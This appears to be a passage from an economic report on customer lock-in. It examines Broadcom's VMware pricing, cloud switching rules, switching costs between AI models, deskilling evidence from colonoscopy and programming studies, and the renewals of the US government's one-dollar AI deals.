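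Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licences, which customers bought once and could use indefinitely, and sold subscriptions instead. It also combined thousands of products into a few large packages, as Haranas (2026) reports in *VMware Price Hike Fears Are ‘Settling Down’ In AI Era For Clients*.

Customers reported much higher bills after Broadcom bought VMware. Within a year of the purchase, Ars Technica's *300 percent price hikes push disgruntled VMware customers toward Broadcom rivals* (2024) described increases of 300%. *Les coûts de licence poussent 90 % des utilisateurs de VMware*, a French report from October 2026, gives increases of 100% to 300% for some customers and up to 1,000% in extreme cases. ITPro's *CISPE claims European Commission gave Broadcom a blank cheque to raise prices* puts the highest at 1,500%. Most of these figures come from unhappy customers or their trade associations.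 They can also be based on comparing the price of one product with the price of a bundle, so the increase is less severe for customers who use the additional products.

The two-period model helps to explain why a change of owner mattered so much. VMware's customers had accumulated switching costs over many years, and the size of the later price increases suggests that VMware's previous managers had charged far less than those costs allowed. Broadcom paid VMware's shareholders for the company, so it did not have to win these customers with a low first price. Network World's *VMware by Broadcom* (2026) puts the deal at $60 billion. According to heise online's *Broadcom's VMware acquisition*, Broadcom's chief executive publicly promised to raise VMware's yearly earnings from just under $5 billion to $8.5 billion within three years, in a market growing by 5% to 8% a year. Customers who signed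 up long before the takeover are unlikely to have received a discount to compensate for it. Their switching costs may not have risen at all in 2023, but the new owner was prepared to use those costs to charge them more.

### Lawsuits and complaints

The British supermarket chain Tesco sued Broadcom in the UK. *Tesco transfère 40 000 charges de travail de serveurs hors de VMware*, another French report, says that Tesco accuses Broadcom of raising prices by 175% and refusing to honour perpetual licences already sold. Tesco also wants compensation for the unplanned cost of leaving, which is a switching cost in the model's terms. If Tesco wins, suppliers will have more reason to keep existing promises. The ruling might do little for a customer whose contract has run out, because a supplier can usually ask for any price at renewal.

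European cloud companies also rely on VMware's software to serve their customers. In July 2025, CISPE (2025), their trade association, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's approval of Broadcom's purchase of VMware. It argues that the Commission failed to assess how the deal would affect competition in server virtualisation. CISPE blames Broadcom for soaring prices, compulsory multi-year subscriptions, and bundles that include unwanted products. Broadcom said it strongly disagreed with the allegations, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators erred in clearing Broadcom's VMware deal* (2025). CISPE has an interest beyond its members' bills, because its associate members include Amazon and Microsoft, which sell alternatives to VMware.

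### Leaving slowly

In January 2026, the software company CloudBolt surveyed 302 people who make computing decisions at North American organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Heise online's *Two years after Broadcom acquisition* reports that 86% of the organisations were reducing their use of VMware, but only 4% had replaced it completely. Ars Technica's *Most VMware users still "actively reducing their VMware footprint," survey finds* adds that 36% had moved less than a quarter of their systems off VMware and 32% between a quarter and a half.

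Other figures suggest that more customers have left, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. Nutanix, a competitor, says about 30,000 customers have moved to it from VMware, according to Ars Technica's *“Negative” views of Broadcom driving thousands of VMware migrations, rival says* (2026). In October 2026, Veloso's *VMware users weigh alternatives as licensing costs rise* reported a survey of 269 VMware users in which 90% were considering alternatives because of higher licensing costs. Rimini Street, which published it, sells support to customers who stop paying the original supplier. Considering an alternative also takes almost no effort, so the 4% is better evidence of how hard it is to leave.

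The time a move off VMware takes varies widely. In the summer of 2026, Sheetz, an American convenience store chain, was moving 838 stores and about 11,000 virtual machines to another product. Ars Technica's *Sheetz moves 838 stores off VMware* (2026) reports that it had finished more than 600 stores, at about 200 a month, without replacing its servers. Every store runs much the same 12 to 14 virtual machines, so Sheetz could work out the move once and repeat it. Tesco confirmed in June 2026 that it was moving 40,000 servers (Hale, 2026, *Tesco dumps thousands of servers off VMware, blames 'abusive conduct' from Broadcom*), and it expects the move to continue through 2027 (Morgan, 2026, *Tesco says it is moving 40,000 workloads off VMware after Broadcom row*). At the same time, it is replacing software from CA Technologies, which Broadcom also owns (Saran, 2026, *Tesco offloads VMware and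 CA software as Broadcom case rolls on*).

CloudBolt also asked what could stop a move altogether. The leading answers were complexity and risk (25%), unexpectedly high costs (23%) and technical limits (21%), according to an article on longform.social. Delay strengthens the supplier's position further when subscriptions last several years. If a customer has one year left on its subscription and needs two to leave, it has to renew, and the supplier knows the customer cannot refuse its terms.

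In the two-period model, the supplier sets its price just low enough that nobody leaves. VMware customers instead moved some of their systems and kept the rest, probably because some systems are easier to move than others. Customers can reduce their bill by moving the easy ones first, but Broadcom can still charge a high price for each of the harder ones that remain.

Broadcom and its partners argue that customers stay because the product is good. Krish Prasad, who runs the VMware Cloud Foundation division, told Haranas that the product costs less than public cloud services and offers better security for AI. Justin Giardina of 11:11 Systems, a VMware partner, said that customers who switch to a competitor get "one-fifth of the features" and have to find and pay for the rest. Broadcom's infrastructure software group, which includes VMware, increased its quarterly revenue by 29% to $8.75 billion.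 This growth could come from a better product or from higher prices for customers who can't leave quickly.

Customers have also won concessions by complaining. Network World reports that Broadcom lengthened the time between major releases from two years to three and extended support for one version from five years to six. Both changes save customers work and make it easier to stay with VMware.

### Cloud computing and the rules on switching

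CloudBolt's respondents most often moved systems to public cloud services, which 72% chose. Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, and they can also be hard to leave.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published its final decision on cloud services in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year, and that Amazon and Microsoft each receive 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. The authority identified obstacles to switching, including *egress fees*, which providers charge for moving data out, and technical differences that force customers to rewrite software and retrain staff. Customer satisfaction could also help explain the low switching rate.

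The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers after at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. Providers may charge customers only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all.

The ban on fees helps more when the fees are large compared with the customer's other switching costs. If 5 of the 30 in the earlier example is a fee, the ban lowers the highest price the provider can later charge from 130 to 125. The remaining 25 is the cost of the customer's own work, which the ban doesn't reduce. VMware's customers mostly complained about complexity, and Ars Technica reports that a third of CloudBolt's respondents lacked people with the right skills.

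### Switching from one AI model to another

A simple application that sends and receives text can be easy to move between AI models, because several providers accept requests in the same format. Moving takes more work when developers have built around one model's peculiarities, for instance by learning which mistakes to check for and adjusting other programs to the way it answers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns that such applications can be costly to "transplant". An institution may also have to leave behind any private version of the model and a long record of past conversations and preferences stored in the provider's format.

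Staff knowledge can lock a customer in even if every file is portable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a customer who uses one developer's model and so learns to adapt it more cheaply. A rival model arrives in the second period. The first developer chooses its fee and its *openness*, which ranges from good documentation to publishing the model's parameters. Openness encourages use now, but it can also make the rival's model easier to adopt later.

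The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer go when the rival arrives. If the customer learns more, the developer still charges a high fee but publishes less, because the customer is now worth keeping. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts the fee to encourage use, because the experience the customer gains will keep it from leaving later. The low price then both wins the first sale and increases the switching cost. The one-dollar deals that AI providers offered US federal agencies in 2025 could have worked this way.

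Forcing a developer to be fully open can therefore reduce how much a customer uses AI, because a developer that can't keep the customer has no reason to charge a low fee at the start. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. A hospital could test whether it does by asking its staff to adapt a second model to one task and comparing the time this takes with the time their first attempt took.

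AI can free customers from other software suppliers. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that companies using AI to write their own software trade dependence on an application's seller for a looser dependence on AI providers. They own the code, and it still runs if they switch to a different AI model. But an outside AI provider sees their code and business rules while its model works on them, and sellers of ordinary software are adding AI features that make their own products harder to leave. Klotz bases these conclusions on economic theory and an assessment of what AI could do in early 2026, and did not measure any company's switching costs.

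AI also reduces switching costs by doing migration work. A team leaving VMware can ask a model to rewrite scripts, convert settings and test whether a program behaves the same on the new system. The earlier table shows this as the unexpected fall from 80 to 30, which benefits customers whose suppliers were counting on the higher figure. AI should help most with clearly specified work. Klotz considered the models available at the time much weaker at moving old systems full of undocumented connections and unwritten rules. Models have improved since then and can often work out what a program does from its code. They still can't determine whether an odd rule in a payroll system is a mistake or part of an old agreement with a union, so somebody at the organisation has to know.

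Institutions could become less dependent on their old software suppliers and more dependent on AI in general. The supplier of a payroll program has less power over a customer that can rebuild the program in a month, but that customer may need an AI provider to rebuild and maintain it.

### Why locked-in customers may check less

A supplier can also exploit a locked-in customer by lowering quality, as Farrell and Klemperer point out. For an AI service, that might mean slower answers or less effort to prevent errors. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) offer a model in which switching costs weaken the customer's monitoring, which in turn weakens the provider's reason to prevent harm.

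Imagine a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters. The provider first decides how much to spend on preventing harmful errors and how much access to give anyone who wants to inspect the system. The hospital then decides how closely to monitor the letters. Monitoring costs money, and in the model it pays only when the hospital can use the evidence to recover part of its loss. If *s* is the switching cost and δ is the share the hospital could recover if switching were free, the share it can actually recover is

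δ / (1 + *s*).

With *s* = 9, evidence is worth a tenth as much to the hospital as it would be with no switching cost, because the hospital can no longer credibly threaten to leave. The hospital monitors less and finds fewer errors, so the regulator has less of the evidence it needs to impose a penalty. The provider expects to pay less in penalties, so it spends less on prevention.

Burnat and Davidson calculate an example in which the chance of harm would be 60% with no prevention. When the switching cost, *s*, is 9, the provider's efforts reduce that chance to 37%. When *s* falls to 1, the hospital monitors more than three times as much and the chance of harm falls to 27%. With no switching cost, the same equations give 21%, so even complete freedom to leave does not eliminate the risk. In the same example, strong independent audits reduce the chance of harm to zero, because auditors can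 find evidence without relying on the hospital or on access that the provider controls.

The provider's paperwork looks the same at every level of lock-in. The provider allows only as much inspection as the hospital's purchasing rules require, because more would cost money and expose it to penalties. A purchasing department that checks only whether the documents are complete couldn't tell a 27% chance of harm from a 37% chance. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

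The percentages are illustrative, and the formula that links switching costs to recovered losses is an assumption. The model also leaves out an important reason to monitor, which is to catch errors before they cause harm. A doctor who reads a discharge letter before it goes out can correct a mistake and protect the patient, whether or not the hospital can leave its provider. A hospital that cannot leave might check more, because it has no other protection. The model fits better where checking serves mainly to support a claim against the supplier. HMRC's 2009 deal may be an example. It suspended price comparisons with the market while granting its suppliers exclusivity, and those comparisons were worth less once HMRC could not take the work elsewhere.

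Burnat and Davidson suggest testing the idea by measuring how closely customers monitor their providers before and after switching becomes easier. The EU's ban on switching charges could provide such a test for cloud services if researchers start measuring this before January 2027.

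## Deskilling: endoscopists and programmers

HMRC lost expertise because people left, though most of them kept their knowledge. An organisation that uses AI might lose expertise even if all its staff stay. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability, in a person or an organisation, because a machine or a supplier now does the work. It affects bargaining because an institution that leaves its AI provider may need its own staff to do the work again.

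People may be unable to do a task unaided for different reasons. A doctor may lose a skill she once had. A trainee may never acquire it, which *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) calls "never-skilling". Or nobody may need the skill any more, as with long division. These cases differ in how long it would take to restore the ability and in whether the institution would ever miss it.

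### Experienced doctors in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial that had it on for some days and off for others. To see how well the doctors did without it, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

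The comparison covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations, 795 before and 648 after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

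Several other explanations are possible. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

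In the second period the patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

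Chance may explain some of the drop. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women and the men had each kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them patients of the five women. This pattern would appear if a few doctors had unusually high rates by chance in autumn 2021, or if the most skilled doctors lost the most skill.

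Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, calls this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. But this evidence against skill loss is weaker than it seems, because advanced adenomas are rare and the data are also consistent with detection falling by nearly half.

The most puzzling result is that examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, no better than the doctors had managed before they had any AI, although a review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI adds about 8 points. Something else, such as the workload or the patients, may have lowered detection in all examinations. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the trials overstate what AI adds because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance has already slipped. Either way, a manager in early 2022 who compared days with AI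 and days without would have seen 25.3% against 22.4% and concluded that the AI was helping.

### What happened in Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial with a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

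Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than forgetting. Their trial could have missed a modest effect, though. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps.

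A Japanese hospital is a closer match to the Polish clinics, because its doctors kept working both with and without AI for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients there and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the researchers included developers of the AI system.

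*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, reports from the same data that doctors working without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors working with it. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, the hospital should worry more about colonoscopies done with AI than about those done without it.

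*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. One study is weak evidence that experts lose a skill within months, but such a loss is more plausible over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

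### Programmers learning something new

The evidence on people who are still learning comes from randomised experiments, which make it easier to identify the cause. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran one for Anthropic, which had no commercial interest in an unfavourable result. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer on request, and the other half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

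On a 27-point scale, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, which is a slightly wider gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, although four people without AI ran out of time and nobody with AI did. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

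Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
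| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. Those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the ones who asked questions may have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a year later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with newer tools that write whole programs, because the user has less reason to think about what to ask.

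Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found something similar after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. In their largest experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without AI, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. Among AI users, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. In an earlier version, the AI group also skipped nearly twice as many problems, but the difference was smaller and not significant when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better design. Participants lost nothing by giving up, whereas a professional usually would.

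Other experiments suggest the opposite. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a trial with about 100 University of Minnesota students, in which those who used AI to make sense of a set of legal materials did better on later work, even without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, and those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests. The gain was still there a week later.

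The results fit together if AI helps learners when it explains the material and harms them when it performs the step they need to practise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school pupils that supports this reading. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. A version that gave more guidance and fewer ready answers reduced the harm. Employers can therefore limit the harm to juniors' learning, although the fastest way to finish a task will often teach them the least.

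### Programmers who won't work without AI

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the second pilot, despite stricter warnings.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a bigger version of this problem. In early 2025 it had found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. That August it started a new trial, which eventually collected data from 57 developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reported that more developers were now refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned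 to be done without AI.

The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most. In METR's raw figures, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the earlier trial and by 4% for new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR believes the real gain is larger. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which will have put some people off, though it considers this the lesser cause.

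This doesn't show that developers have lost a skill. One of them avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so he could apparently still do it without AI. But for his employer, going back to work without AI would mean paying for ten times as many hours on such tasks, or losing him to a firm that allows AI. In Emerson's terms, the employer has become more dependent because it wants the service more, even though its staff are as capable as before. The developers objected to working without any AI, so this dependence is on AI providers as a group rather than on any single one. METR's developers could go back to using AI whenever they liked, unlike the customers who lost access to two Claude models in June 2026.

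### When a missing skill weakens the outside option

How much a lost skill matters depends on how much warning the institution gets. Suppose a hospital's doctors have become careless when working without AI, but recover after three months of practice. If the service stops tomorrow, patients will get worse examinations for three months. If the hospital has a year's notice, it can retrain everyone first, and its outside option is almost intact. The loss also matters if the provider switches off the service during a price dispute, because the hospital does badly for as long as it holds out and so will settle for worse terms.

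Advance notice helps much less when nobody acquired the skill in the first place. Staff who have never learned to read a scan or debug a program cannot regain the skill through practice, and training them may take longer than any contract allows. In the meantime, they may also be unable to judge the provider's work. The gap in debugging in Shen and Tamkin's experiment is therefore more worrying than a gap in writing code would have been, because an institution may never again need people to write routine code by hand, but it does need people who can tell when the code is wrong.

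Losing a skill doesn't weaken an institution's outside option if the institution wouldn't need that skill after leaving its provider. If a hospital can replace one dictation program with another within a day, it loses nothing when its last fast typist retires. It is hard to know which skills an institution can safely lose, and the answer depends less on the skill than on the supply of the tool that replaces it. The same hospital would need its typists if every dictation program ran on one provider's model and that provider withdrew it.

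### Too few juniors

Organisations can usually cope when one person loses a skill, because a colleague can take over, but this doesn't work if no colleague has learned it. Junior staff traditionally learn by doing simple work under supervision, and organisations often give that work to AI first. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that this could produce a generation of clinicians who are less prepared to work without AI.

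The damage would be slow to appear. A hospital group with 40 specialists, two of whom retire each year, might stop taking trainees because AI now does the trainees' work. If training takes five years, the trainees it already has would replace everyone who retires in that time, so it would still have 40 specialists and a lower wage bill. By year ten it would have 30. If it resumed training then, the first new specialists would be ready in year fifteen, when only 20 of the old ones remained. The remaining specialists would also have to do the teaching, possibly after years of leaving the basic work to AI.

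One hospital in this position could hire specialists from another, which gives each hospital a reason to stop training its own and save the cost. If they all stop, there will be nobody to recruit, and every institution's outside option will get worse at once. Professional rules may not prevent this. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, points out that the legal profession's rules on responsibility assume a continuing supply of expert lawyers.

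There are early signs that fewer people are training to become programmers. Enrolment in computer science at four-year American universities fell by 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, the steepest fall of any field, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Students may be reacting to a fall in junior jobs or to predictions of one. It will take years to find out whether experienced programmers become scarce as a result.

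A smaller intake can be reasonable. If AI reliably does most of the work, the hospital group may need only 20 specialists to check it and cover interruptions. AI could also shorten the training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality. The study is too small to settle whether AI improves training, but it is a reason not to assume that every trainee who uses AI learns less.

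### Calculators and autopilots

The usual reply is that people have long been losing skills to machines and are better off overall. For example, calculators made most people worse at long division, and hardly anyone regrets it.

Calculators are a good bargain partly because the owner pays once, and the manufacturer can't later raise the price, change the answers or take the machine back. If it breaks, many other firms sell one just as good. Losing the skill of arithmetic therefore gives nobody power over the user. An institution that rents AI from a provider has none of these protections unless it can switch easily. An open-weight model on the institution's own computers comes much closer to a calculator, provided that it does the work well enough.

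Autopilots are a harder case, because a pilot may have to take over from one in seconds. Werfelman (2015) describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had got worse at the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. However, *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization found many pilots deficient in basic hand-flying skills.

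Aviation regulators are trying to limit the loss of manual flying skills. EASA, the European regulator, recommends but does not require that airlines balance automation against the need to maintain these skills. The American regulator advises airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*. The autopilot is a net gain in aviation, where the industry also spends money on having pilots practise without it.

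Rough arithmetic shows how far the reply holds for colonoscopy. Suppose doctors originally find adenomas in 28% of examinations, then find them in 36% with AI, but their unaided rate slips to 22%. Compared with the original rate, patients gain 8 points when the AI works and lose 6 when it doesn't, so they are better off overall if it works more than 43% of the time. Now suppose Budzyń and colleagues are right that trials compare AI with doctors who have already slipped. AI then raises detection from 22% to only 30%, a gain of 2 points over the original rate, so it has to work more than 75% of the time. Any decent service would manage that, so the reply is right about the patients even in this less favourable case.

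It is wrong about the hospital's bargaining position. In the second case, AI has improved detection by 2 points, but the hospital would lose 8 points by giving it up, so the provider can base its price on that 8-point loss.

The hospital could limit this by having its doctors work without AI on one day in twenty, much as pilots practise flying by hand. It would also see early whether their unaided detection was falling. If detection were 8 points lower on those days, the average would drop by 0.4 points, so doctors would miss an adenoma they would otherwise have found in one patient in 250. Doctors might reasonably refuse to expose patients to that risk and practise on recorded examinations instead.

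## Low first prices: AI for US federal agencies and the renewals of 2026

Many US federal agencies used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a year at a price of a dollar or less, and their agreements came up for renewal in autumn 2026. A provider can profit from a customer having fewer alternatives only when it next sets a price. The renewals are therefore an early test of the two-period model, in which a supplier sells cheaply at first and charges more once its customers would find it costly to leave.

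### A dollar per agency

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole federal government. Under a programme called OneGov, it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of all agencies, which used to make their own deals. In August 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, for a year for $1, however many people the agency employed. OpenAI also offered training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

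Anthropic agreed to the same price for Claude. GSA said this offer also covered Congress and the courts, and that Anthropic would help agencies build Claude into their work. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, a web page for government buyers, Google also took 20% off its cloud services and halved some of its fees for moving data out. The same page lists ChatGPT at $1 per user rather than per agency, which would still be a very low price.

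The stated purpose was to get the government using AI quickly. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, later said that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. Such a trial is valuable to a buyer because an agency that has used an assistant for a year knows which tasks it suits and roughly how much of it to buy. HMRC could not have known its future computing needs this well in 2004.

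By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, which made the products available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Fewer people have probably used them. OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local governments.

GSA credits the AI agreements with saving $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it says they reached. The Bot Mutiny blog post *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) points out that GSA does not explain how it calculated its savings. If GSA compared the promotional price with the normal one, $1.4 billion is roughly what the same access would have cost without the promotion, though agencies would surely have bought less at normal prices.

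Other sellers had reason to object, because a small company can't easily give its product away for a year. Bell reports in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* that Ask Sage, which provides an AI platform, challenged the deals before the Government Accountability Office within days. If rivals drop out during the promotion, agencies will have fewer alternatives at renewal, even if their staff could switch easily.

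### The rule against buying in

In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law at George Washington University, criticised the offers. FedScoop quotes her argument that a nominal price makes a purchase look exciting and low-risk, while the lifetime costs and dependence come later. She thinks agencies are tied to a product by habit rather than by technology, because people store their projects in it, organise their work around it and dread moving. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, and she urged them to secure terms while they still could.

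Habit can also make it harder for an agency to stop using AI altogether. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency lets its contract lapse, some staff may keep using AI through personal accounts, where the agency has less control over its data.

Tillipman's argument draws on a rule from 1983, the *Buying-in* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Buying in means bidding below expected costs and planning to recover the money later. The supplier might do this by raising the contract price after winning, for example by overcharging for changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The government's contracting officer has to stop the supplier from recovering its losses in these ways.

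The regulation also tells officials to prevent the problem by getting a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical. They can ask for a single price covering several years, or buy the first year with a *priced option*, a right to buy more later at a price both sides fix now. For example, an agency that accepted ChatGPT for $1 in 2025 could have asked for the right to buy a second year at $10 per user per month. OpenAI could then have charged no more than that at renewal, even if the agency had become dependent on ChatGPT.

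The 2025 offers may not have been buying-in as the regulation defines it. The definition requires the supplier to expect artificially high prices later, but a provider might accept a loss to win customers who will then pay the normal price. The duty concerning follow-on contracts applies only where officials analyse the supplier's costs, and when they buy commercial software, they more often compare its price with other prices.

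Strict enforcement would also discourage low first offers, since few suppliers would charge one dollar if the government always stopped them from earning back the discount. A priced option is a reasonable compromise because it lets the supplier recover an amount both sides know at the start and protects the buyer if leaving is harder than expected.

### What happened when the offers ended

The three offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. Resellers had indicated on their pages that Google's customers would then have to renew at a price per user, and that OpenAI's price would depend on the number of users. Neither change happened in the first round of renewals.

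OpenAI's new agreement, which started on 1 October and lasts 27 months, switched to charging by the *token*, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. GSA announced a 50% discount on tokens, with no access fee and no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can also use the agreement. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* adds that OpenAI waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month and that the deal makes ChatGPT available to about 23 million people.

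Anthropic extended its old offer by a month, according to Will (2026) in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. It then also moved to charging by the token, with a 40% discount and no minimum. GSA agreed to this while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Google has not raised its price. In November it extended the $0.47 offer a second time, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

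The following prices come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's new name for AI.)

| Product | Promotional price | Price in late November 2026 | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
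| Grok, from xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

These prices are a poor guide to what agencies will pay in total. Bot Mutiny notes that GSA's documents give neither a price per token nor the list price before the discount. It also found no data by late October on whether any agency had ordered under OpenAI's new terms. With a percentage discount, the provider can still charge agencies more by raising its list price, though it would then have to charge its private customers more too.

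The bill will depend heavily on how agencies use AI. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $10 worth of tokens a month at list price. With 50% off, it pays $600,000 a year. If it then gives one task in ten to an AI agent, which works through many steps on its own and uses ten times as many tokens as a simple question, the bill rises to $1.14 million at the same price per token. Ten times is a moderate assumption, since the consultancy McKinsey puts the range at five to thirty times, according to *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026).

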